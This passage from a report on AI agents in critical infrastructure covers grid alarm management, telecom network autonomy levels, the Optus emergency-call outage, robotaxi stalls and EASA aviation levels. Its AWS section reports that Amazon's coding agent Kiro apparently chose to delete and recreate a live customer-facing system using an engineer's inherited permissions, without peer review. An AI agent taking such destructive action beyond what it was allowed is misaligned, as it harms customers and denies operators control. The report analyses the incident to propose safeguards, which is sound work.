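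However, the relay would not solve the problem in the example. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the American grid and much of Canada's, generally requires companies to set these relays so that they do not trip at or below 150% of a line's four-hour rating. Opening a busy line pushes its power onto neighbouring lines and can overload them too, so the rule gives dispatchers time to deal with the overload. At 115%, the relay would normally not trip until the line sagged into something and caused a short circuit. The company therefore needs the conventional program for overloads as well as relays for faults.

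### What NERC requires of people and software

In a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC treats these tools mainly as support for the people who run the grid. Unlike its white papers, NERC's standards are binding, and several affect AI agents even though none is specific to AI.

American grid companies must staff their real-time operating desks with NERC-certified people, so they can't leave a desk to an AI agent, however well it performs in tests. They must also assess their part of the grid at least every 30 minutes, have a plan for bringing it back within its limits, and start that plan when the grid exceeds them.

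The standards do not specify which commands the certified dispatcher must approve personally. A company could probably let software send routine commands under the dispatcher's supervision, as conventional programs have long done when adjusting power stations every few seconds. The standards require the company to act on the overloaded line in time but don't specify whether the agent may start the shift. It would help if NERC required companies to list the commands an agent may send alone, just as they must already document the ratings of their lines.

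### Where grid operators use AI

The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid uses an AI tool called Optimizer to deploy control energy, the extra power that keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. Power suppliers submit offers. The tool decides how much the grid needs, picks the cheapest suitable offers and activates them automatically, while staff keep an overview.

This transfers real but limited decision authority to the tool. It chooses from offers that suppliers have already made, and a mistaken choice often means a higher bill or a small imbalance that the next adjustment can correct. Large errors could still endanger the grid, so the tool needs fixed limits on how much power it can activate. This use is a narrow form of the power dispatch that China's policy on agents promotes.

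California's grid operator, CAISO, has tried an AI tool that advises the staff who check maintenance requests. Companies ask CAISO for permission to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance, and staff check each request. An incomplete or inaccurate request, such as one with the wrong date for disconnecting a line, can cause problems in real-time operation. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes the tool, a prototype "co-pilot" from the software company OATI that learns from past data and operating procedures and looks for anomalies in new requests.

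CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* confirms that the pilot uses large language models. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI first spent months meeting more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked and what they found difficult. The project roughly fits the Five Eyes agencies' idea of starting with low-risk tasks, because staff can correct a poor recommendation before anyone disconnects a line.

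ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also presents machine learning as help for people. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give dispatchers real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. ERCOT considers the benefits proven. These accounts all come from the operators or their suppliers, so they are better evidence of what the tools are for than of how often the tools are wrong.

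The comparison suggests that the type of AI matters less than the range of actions it can take. Swissgrid can automate a narrow choice that recurs constantly and has a measurable result. CAISO's requests contain free text and unusual cases. A language model can help to read these, but they are harder to check with a formula.

### How many alarms a person can handle

All these arrangements depend on the dispatcher noticing a warning in time. Process industries have studied this problem for decades and usually take their benchmarks from two documents. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, describes an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 gives a similar figure of about six an hour and puts the most an operator can manage at about 12 an hour. More than ten alarms in ten minutes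 count as an alarm flood.

These are benchmarks for industrial plants, not proven limits on human attention. A dispatcher can confirm ten routine messages faster than they can handle one alarm that needs a phone call and a calculation. But control rooms can exceed the benchmarks by so much that the exact figure hardly matters. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the American energy laboratory formerly called NREL, uses a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of a problem for its control-room language model, eGridGPT. That is more than 80 times the upper benchmark.

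The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows the danger of flooding operators with alarms. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until it broke a pipe in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

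Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant had marked most of its alarms as high priority, which made the labels nearly useless. The display screens also lacked a good overview of the process, so the operators could not easily tell that more liquid was entering part of the plant than leaving it.

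Fewer alarms might have helped the operators see this, but the false valve signal and the poor screens would still have misled them. The case is therefore stronger evidence for better alarm design than for any particular filter.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, an alarm failure contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working shortly after 14:14. The screens showed no sign of the failure, and the dispatchers took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal.

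Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines sagged into trees and shut down, although each was carrying less than its rated load. The dispatchers received no alarms for them. A neighbouring company had already phoned at 14:32 about a brief fault on one of these lines, but FirstEnergy's staff had seen no alarm and discounted the report. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not make clear to the dispatchers that the alarms had also stopped working.

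Just before 16:06 a fourth line shut down and the failure began to spread across the region. The line had not touched a tree, but its relay wrongly registered the heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit, the kind of error NERC's 150% rule is meant to prevent. Independent protection equipment can therefore make a blackout worse if engineers set it badly.

The joint investigation by the American and Canadian governments listed the company's poor awareness of its own grid among the main causes, along with inadequate tree cutting. Working alarms would have given the dispatchers up to an hour to reduce the load. NERC now requires grid companies to have a monitor that notifies dispatchers when the alarm processor fails.

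### Does AI filtering help?

Several organisations are developing AI for managing alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American organisation funded largely by power companies, presented an alarm-management application called aLLarMa at a webinar in April, according to its agenda (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents NLR's SEA-IT, an alarm tool that runs its AI model on the power company's premises. Running the model locally keeps grid data away from outside cloud services and lets the tool work without an internet connection. There appear to be no published field trials showing that either tool helps dispatchers respond faster or miss fewer serious faults.

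If 5 of the 1,000 alarms in an hour matter and a filter hides 99% of the other 995, about ten unimportant alarms remain. The dispatcher then sees roughly 15 alarms an hour, which is far fewer than 1,000 but still above the upper benchmark of 12.

If the filter also hides 5% of the important alarms, it will hide 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 of them an hour, or one every four hours of flooding. A dispatcher facing 1,000 alarms would probably miss more. The filter could therefore reduce missed faults overall, even though it introduces a new way to miss them. On a quiet day with six alarms an hour, the dispatcher can read every alarm, so a filter would help little.

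AI that looks for new kinds of fault can also add to operators' workload. CISA warns that AI may raise false alarms that distract operators, and advises companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks a day, 10 of which involve a real fault. If it catches 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, it produces 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The detector is right in about 99% of its checks, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, so staff will soon learn to ignore them.

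A filtered list gives dispatchers less reason to look at the measurements, so if the filter is reliable, they may instead trust it too much, as the students in the flight experiment trusted their aid. If the filter stopped working, its empty list could look the same as on a quiet night, as FirstEnergy's did.

Companies can reduce these risks by letting the AI group and rank alarms while keeping the full list available. For example, when a substation loses power, the AI could gather 200 related alarms under one heading, with the original messages underneath. Fixed rules should send the most serious alarms straight to the dispatcher, bypassing the AI. The company can also send a test alarm through the filter every minute and have a separate device sound a warning if the test alarm doesn't arrive. This would detect a complete failure of the filter, but not a case where it passed the test alarm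 and wrongly hid a real one.

Engineers should clean up the alarms first. If a faulty sensor produces 300 alarms an hour, repairing it removes them without the risk of hiding other alarms, and alarms that never require action should probably be removed. This takes months of work by people who know the plant, which partly explains the appeal of an AI filter. A company that still needs a filter can test it by replaying recorded alarm floods to dispatchers with and without it, and measuring how many serious faults they miss and how long they take to act.

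## Telecoms and cloud services: automated changes to live networks

Telecom operators change their networks all day, rerouting traffic around broken cables, adjusting antennas and installing software. Most of this work consists of sending commands to computers, so it is easier to automate than much of the work in a power plant. But a wrong command can cut off service to a region within seconds.

### Six levels of network autonomy

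TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, publishes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far a network runs itself. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, the scale scores five tasks at each level: awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision about what to do, its execution, and the "intent", or goal. The table shows who performs each task.

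| Level | Observe | Analyse | Decide | Execute | Set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2: partial | Both | Both | People | System | People |
| 3: conditional | System | Both | Both | System | People |
| 4: high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5: full | System | System | System | System | System |

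Suppose a mobile mast loses half its capacity. At level 2, the system helps find the cause, an engineer picks the remedy and the system applies it. At level 4, the engineer has already set a goal, such as keeping dropped calls below 1%, and the system finds the cause, picks the remedy and applies it.

As a guide to who may decide, the scale leaves every operating decision to people up to level 2 and none at level 4. At level 3, "both" could mean that an engineer approves every change, or that the system makes small changes alone and refers large ones. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has a parallel table with the same five tasks. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces the table's note that the pattern of collaboration depends on the scenario and is outside the framework. An operator at level 3 therefore still has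 to decide which changes need approval.

3GPP is more specific about repairing faults. At level 3, the system can choose the recovery action for certain faults, but it works from control information that people have specified, according to iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*. At level 4, in certain scenarios, the system also generates that control information. It would then be helping to write the rules that limit its own repairs, which Millstone's design for office agents forbids.

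The scale also doesn't measure consequences. Retuning one antenna and shutting down a gateway that carries emergency calls both count as "execution", although the second can lead to deaths. A network operator could sensibly aim for level 4 for the first task and stay at level 2 for the second.

### Who has reached level 4

Few operators claim to run highly autonomous networks. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts the share at 6% and projects that 22% will reach level 4 within three years. A report hosted by Nokia, which sells network equipment, places most operators between levels 2 and 3 on the TM Forum scale. China Mobile, the largest mobile operator by subscribers, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025, but that target doesn't show what level it has achieved.

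Older claims are hard to compare because operators had no standard way to measure their level of autonomy until TM Forum standardised its method further in 2024. Even now, a claim means little unless the operator names the task, the part of the network and the assessor. A network could reach level 4 for saving electricity at night while its engineers still approve every change to call routing.

The choice of assessor also matters. TM Forum's *Autonomous networks level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) includes contributions from the Indonesian operator Telkomsel and suppliers such as ZTE and Whale Cloud. Suppliers know the technology well, but they benefit when operators treat a higher level as progress. A regulator should ask for an assessor who did not sell the system. It should also ask what share of automated changes staff later had to reverse, because the level shows who performs a task but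 not how well it is done.

### Amazon's coding agent and the December interruption

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, how much they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that the agent's decision led to a 13-hour outage.

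According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people because AWS had not published its internal report. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It did not say how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro had deleted anything. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

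The two accounts of the December event are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a drastic repair and a badly configured role may have allowed it. Amazon argued that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or manual action, and it is true that any tool or person can be given excess permissions. But a conventional script deletes a system only if someone has written that step into it, and an engineer who knows that customers are using the system might hesitate to delete it. An agent can choose that step itself, so excess permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them.

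Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports. One small interruption can't show whether they are, so Amazon would have to compare failure rates for similar changes made with and without agents.

### Inherited permissions and missing review

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Suppose an engineer may restart, resize and delete a service but needs to delete one only twice a year. An agent that uses the engineer's account can delete the service during any task, even a restart. This falls short of least privilege, and if the log shows only the engineer's name, no one can tell from it whether the engineer or the agent chose the deletion.

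The engineers in the reported incidents also did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action, but that the engineer in December had "broader permissions than expected". Even when Kiro does request authorisation, the person who gives it may have set the task and want it finished. A colleague is more likely to question why a repair requires deleting anything.

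Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. In doing so, it largely conceded that review had been missing, whatever the AI's role. How much the review helps depends on what the reviewer approves. Someone who approves an hour of access may not have seen a deletion that the agent proposes 40 minutes later.

*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper funded by Microsoft, recommends recording what each agent is authorised to do and making that authorisation revocable based on the agent's behaviour and surroundings. At Amazon, such a system might have withdrawn Kiro's access when a repair turned into a deletion. To do so reliably, it would need a fixed rule, such as blocking any deletion in production that lacks a fresh approval.

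The stakes were low in this case because customers could manage without a spending report. They would be much higher if an agent had the same freedom over the systems that keep a cloud region running. An unrelated AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

### The Optus emergency-call failure

A far more serious failure, which involved no AI, happened in Australia on 18 September 2025. Nokia engineers were upgrading a firewall (a device that filters network traffic) for Optus, the country's second-largest telecom company. For almost 14 hours, many customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales could not reach the emergency number, Triple Zero (000).

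Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, which the company published in December. During the outage, 455 of 605 attempted emergency calls (75%) failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports that two deaths were related to unconnected calls, while Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* links the outage to four deaths.

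The upgrade was the sixteenth of 18, and the first 15 had succeeded. According to TelSoc's *News and Events*, a newsletter that reprints detailed reports on the review, none of the six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment. This time an Optus engineer chose to isolate it "to err on the side of caution", which meant someone also had to divert the traffic. Nokia picked a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include this step, although it had used a newer one at the same site weeks before. Three peer reviews missed the omission.

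Nokia had also classified the work as "no impact", so it did not get a deeper engineering review. When Nokia locked the gateway, ordinary calls soon switched to another route, but emergency calls did not, because each one required the phone to register again and select where to try next.

An earlier repair probably made this worse. Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, so that certain Google phones could retry sooner after a failed call. The review found no other significant difference between how Optus's network and the others handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the 600 seconds.

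### Fourteen hours of warnings

Optus did not lack warnings, as TelSoc's timeline shows.

| Time on 18 September | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia locks the gateway |
| Minutes later | A first alert goes off, and Nokia attributes it to the planned work |
| About half an hour after that | A second alert goes off; Optus asks whether the firewall work caused it, but nobody investigates |
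| From 10:13 | Customers begin to report that they cannot reach Triple Zero; five do so by 14:11 |
| 13:31 | South Australia's ambulance service notifies Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

Optus gave the instruction that ended the outage 49 minutes after the ambulance service's message. If staff had responded as quickly to the second alert, they could have restored service at around 2 a.m. They had only two alerts to handle, unlike the refinery operators at Milford Haven. But they expected alerts during maintenance, so a real fault looked like a side effect of the work.

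Checks after the change also showed call failures rising, and nobody noticed. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. Australia's emergency service received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 40,000 a day, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). The 455 failures equal about 1% of that daily figure, but 75% of the attempted calls that the lock affected. Optus carries only part of the national traffic, so the failures would have been a larger share of its own total, but still far below 75%.

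The customers' reports were more useful than either alert because they identified the fault exactly. Call-centre staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and did not pass the reports on. A warning system for a public service therefore has to include its call-centre staff.

Schott attributed the mistakes to "a lack of care about a critical service" and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, objects that this does not explain why competent people chose the wrong procedure or found the alerts unremarkable. It also points out that the engineer who did the upgrade followed the approved procedure correctly.

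The objection is persuasive, and it matters for automation. An agent that never tires might prevent the next outage if the cause was carelessness. But if the cause was a flawed procedure that three reviewers had approved, an agent would have carried it out too, perhaps at more sites. Software could still have helped, without a language model, by comparing the plan with the six earlier upgrades and flagging the new isolation step.

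### Safer changes to live networks

The AWS and Optus cases together support four controls, though neither shows that any one of them would be enough.

Each agent should have its own credentials, as the Five Eyes guide also recommends, with fewer rights than the engineer who uses it. The AWS case is the main reason for this. Separate credentials would not have helped Optus, where authorised people made an authorised change.

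Operators should also introduce changes in stages and check the result of each stage before starting the next. Optus had in a sense done this, completing 15 upgrades successfully, but the sixteenth followed a different procedure. Earlier successes are evidence only about the same action under similar conditions. If an agent changes its method between sites, the operator should treat the next site as if it were the first.

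The operator should test how to undo a change before making it. Unlocking the Optus gateway took minutes once somebody gave the order, so almost all of the delay came from discovering the fault. A deleted system is much harder to restore. An operator could require an agent to disconnect the old system and keep it intact for a day before anyone deletes it. This uses some storage, but it lets the operator reconnect the system during that day if the change causes problems.

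Finally, the operator should monitor the service users receive, here by placing emergency calls from the affected area. With 75% of calls failing, the chance that three independent test calls would all connect is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so three calls after the lock would probably have exposed the fault. Calls from identical phones are not really independent, because Apple and Samsung handsets behaved differently in laboratory tests, so engineers should use several models. They also need to wait at least a minute for each call to connect, since successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds.

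TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) reports that Optus now places about 2,000 test calls a day and monitors them by areas much smaller than a state, of which Australia has about 340. If Optus spreads the calls evenly, each area gets one roughly every four hours, which is slow for detecting a local fault. An outage across 70 areas, about the size of the one in September, would affect a test call every three or four minutes. The test calls also add some load to the emergency service, so operators have to coordinate them with the people who answer.

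An operator can use these tests to trigger an automatic reversal. If two of three test calls fail after an agent changes a gateway, a separate program restores the old settings and alerts an engineer. The agent should not be able to cancel the tests or dismiss the alert, or it could repeat Nokia's mistake of explaining the warning away.

### Telecom security rules

Australian law requires telecom operators to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls to the right destination. According to the Department of Infrastructure, operators are also responsible for detecting faults that may affect emergency calls, and must check on the welfare of people whose calls fail in a major outage. These duties apply whether an engineer or an AI agent changes the network.

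In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecom regulator, took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches. Each carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA, 2026), for a theoretical total of about A$251 million. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million over an outage in November 2023, which did not prevent the next outage. The court has not yet ruled.

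The regulator, ACMA, has also begun to look at how operators prepare changes. According to its *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), ACMA directed Optus to hand over information about the company's outage procedures and its testing before system changes. ACMA also registered an industry code that covers testing networks and phones for emergency calls.

American rules emphasise warnings. Phone companies must notify emergency call centres within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that may affect 911 calls. This rule would have done little to help Optus's customers during the first 13 hours, because the company had not yet recognised the outage.

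The EU's detailed security rules under NIS2 cover cloud and data centre companies but not telephone networks, which fall under the directive's general duties. A cloud company must document its changes and, if its risk assessment shows this is needed, test them before they go live. It must also give unique identities to systems as well as users, which supports giving AI agents separate credentials.

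Britain's telecom security regulations of 2022 come closest to an approval gate. They require two authorised people for any "significant or manual" change to a function critical to the network's security, one to propose it and another to approve it. Operators must also have a way to produce immediate alerts about manual changes to these functions, and must keep the relevant records for at least 13 months.

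None of these rules sets separate requirements for AI agents. Under the British wording, a significant change by an agent would still need two people, but a minor one might need neither approval nor an alert, because it is not obviously "manual". Nokia wrongly classified the Optus work as having no impact. An agent that made the same mistake could make the change without a second person, unless the operator decides in advance which changes count as significant.

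## Transport: stalled robotaxis and levels of automation in aviation

Approval from a second person helps only if that person can answer in time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo was running about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stopped in the road and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could cross a junction. So many requests arrived at about the same time that the staff fell behind.

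### Why the cars stopped

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases the software also has an approval gate, where a remote employee must confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes these employees as a "fleet response" team that answers requests from the software. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that a car waits until someone responds to its request, which usually happens promptly.

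On an ordinary day, a broken traffic light produces questions only from the few cars that pass it. A power cut turns off many lights at once, so cars all over the affected area start asking together. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, Axios reports, and power failed at some of Waymo's own facilities. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and gives this sequence:

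| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests rise well above their usual volume, and staff take longer to answer |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
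| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo did not explain why the surge began five hours after the first lights failed. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit junctions harder for the software to judge, but this is a guess.

In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is fairly good evidence that the software could handle such junctions, although it doesn't show how many crossings needed a person's approval. According to the later filing, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 23:00 and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 60 or so, people had to retrieve it.

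The commission's definition of a stoppage covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo pointed out that the total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The total therefore overstates the effect of the approval rule. The number of requests, the number of staff on duty and the longest wait would be more informative. Waymo's answer gave none of these figures, although the commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted.

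Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The published figures support this view, since most of the cars could drive on once they received an answer or the road cleared.

### Two hundred requests in a minute

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue builds up. The numbers are invented. Suppose 200 requests arrive evenly over one minute, and staff clear 40 a minute in order of arrival. Request number *k* arrives after *k*/200 minutes and gets its answer after *k*/40 minutes, so the car waits:

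*k*/40 − *k*/200 = *k*/50 minutes

The hundredth car waits two minutes and the last one waits four. If all 200 requests arrived at once, the last car would wait 200/40 = 5 minutes. Even in the milder first case, with staff working continuously, about half the cars would be stationary for at least two minutes, which is California's threshold for a stoppage.

A real surge would probably last longer. If 200 requests a minute keep arriving for three minutes, staff clear 120 of the 600, and the last car waits 12 minutes. A waiting car does not send another request, so the queue can't grow larger than the fleet. In a fleet of 800 cars, the longest wait would be about 20 minutes, with almost every car stopped in the road.

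If 10 requests a minute is normal, the same team can handle four times the usual load, so on most days it would look generously staffed. To keep the longest wait in the one-minute surge down to a minute, the company would need to clear 100 requests a minute, or 10 times the usual load. At 30 seconds per request, that takes 50 people on duty instead of 20. Cutting the time per request to 15 seconds would also shorten the wait, but staff might then approve crossings without looking properly.

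The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that pictures from the outage showed some robotaxis blocking others. If the tenth car in the queue for help is stuck behind the 150th, answering the tenth first won't get it moving. Staff who treat each car separately may therefore work hard but clear very little of the jam.

### What a car should do when nobody answers

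Few companies will pay 50 people to be on standby for a blackout, so a rule that requires human approval needs a safe default for when staff are busy. A bank can refuse a payment, but a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out has no equally harmless option. Crossing without approval may injure someone, and staying put may block an ambulance. Axios notes that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could put lives at risk after an earthquake or a fire.

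The best time to choose is before the car reaches the junction. If the expected wait exceeds, say, 30 seconds, the car could turn off the road or park out of traffic. The company could also stop accepting rides in the area to reduce new requests. Waymo did not pause its service and direct its cars to pull over until about 55 minutes after the surge began. In the invented example, 480 cars were waiting after three minutes.

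### What Waymo changed, and what California asked

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. By the end of January it had made two changes that affect the queue. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. If the marking let cars settle 80% of the 200 requests themselves, 40 would remain, and the staff could clear those as they arrived.

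Under the second change, cars will decide for themselves whether to cross some junctions that a person would previously have checked. The 7,000 crossings give Waymo some grounds for this. But junctions are most disorderly during a blackout, so the company should count near misses at dark signals as well as delays. Waymo's filing describes a team of incident managers on duty around the clock but doesn't give the alert's threshold, so outsiders can't judge whether the alert would have gone off at 17:05 or 17:40.

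At a commission conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number of stoppages three weeks later.

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, held their own hearing on 2 March. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that they watched video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Waymo's filing mentioned two cars that first responders had moved by hand. Both accounts can be true, but the number of cars moved by hand is a poor measure of the harm, because a fire crew can lose time behind a car without moving it.

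Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. Missy Cummings of George Mason University disagrees, and Insurance Journal reports her view that the outage highlights the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Her case is stronger. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, in Mexico Business News, reports that city officials had documented dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic before the commission approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Waymo found out only during the outage that its confirmation rule no longer suited its fleet. A regulator could require each company to state how many requests its staff can clear in a minute and what its cars do when requests exceed that number, and then test both in a drill.

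### More than 100 cars stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, over 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stalled in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports. Police began receiving calls at 20:57, and traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

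The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That could mean a faulty software update, a lost connection or a crashed server, and each would need a different remedy. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the cars could not receive their answers. Stopping in traffic is a poor fail-safe on an elevated road. A car should be able to reach a safer place using only its own equipment, though this would fail if the fault were in its driving software.

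In both cities, many cars depended on one support system, so they failed together. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, suggests that such failures may be harder for robotaxi companies to handle than isolated accidents. They would barely show up in a safety record measured in accidents per kilometre.

By 29 April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was among the agencies involved. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also stopped new testing projects, required local governments to strengthen safety reviews and affected Baidu's competitors. In May the same ministry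 co-signed the policy on AI agents, which promotes their use in traffic command.

China's response was much tougher than California's, which consisted mainly of questions. Including Baidu's competitors also made sense, since they may depend on central systems in the same way. But a ban on expansion only limits the size of the next stoppage, and the cars already on the road could still stall. To prevent that, the local safety reviews would have to test what a whole fleet does when its central system fails.

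### Who holds authority at each aviation level

In aviation, regulators usually examine a system before it carries passengers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, classifies AI by how much authority people give it. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, includes a level 0 for software that only gathers and analyses information.

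| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1A: augmentation; 1B: help with decisions | Person, with the AI's support | Person | Person |
| 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration | Person, or the AI under the person's direction | Person or AI | Person, who gives up part of it but can override the AI at any time |
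| 3A: supervised advanced automation | AI | AI | AI, while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | AI | AI | AI, with no person involved |

Suppose two aircraft are on converging courses. At level 1, the software suggests a new heading, and the air traffic controller decides whether to use it and radios the pilot. At level 2, the software can send the instruction itself, but the controller oversees it and can cancel the instruction. At level 3A, the software manages the aircraft while a person elsewhere keeps watch.

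EASA considers the person accountable at levels 1 and 2, as in current practice. It has said that guidance for level 3 will have to cover how the transfer of authority affects accountability. In its 2026 paper, it advises regulators to ask who remains responsible for a decision after such a transfer, but doesn't answer the question.

EASA's levels do not apply to cars, but a Waymo car normally works much like level 3A. When it sends a request for permission at a dark signal, it drops to something like level 2, with a person making the decision. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and tells regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. The role of Waymo's remote staff would have been realistic on most days, but on 20 December they did not have enough time to use their authority over every waiting car.

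### The evidence a developer must supply

The 2024 concept paper groups the evidence that EASA expects into four "building blocks":

- Trustworthiness analysis: a description of the application, with assessments of its safety, security and ethics.
- AI assurance: evidence that the training data are correct and representative, and that the model works adequately on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. The system must also record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations.
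- Human factors: evidence that users get clear, reliable explanations in time to act on them, and that people and the AI can work together.
- Safety risk mitigation: measures to deal with the risk that remains because nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its results.

Every application needs the full trustworthiness analysis. The depth of the other three depends on the AI's level and on how serious a failure would be. The developer of the controller's software would presumably have to show that the training data included storms, emergencies and unusual traffic, and that a controller could reject a bad heading before the aircraft got too close to each other.

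EASA also limits where AI can be used. Aviation software has an assurance level that reflects the consequences of failure. For software on aircraft, EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only below the two highest levels, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. It is stricter with models that find patterns in unlabelled data. TM Forum's scale for telecom networks sets no such limit.

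A ceiling may keep AI out of functions where it could prevent accidents, and EASA accepts that some applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit. But EASA is cautious because there is not yet an accepted way to show that a model meets some of the agency's most demanding requirements. It has said it will revisit the limits as experience grows.

### Aviation rules in progress

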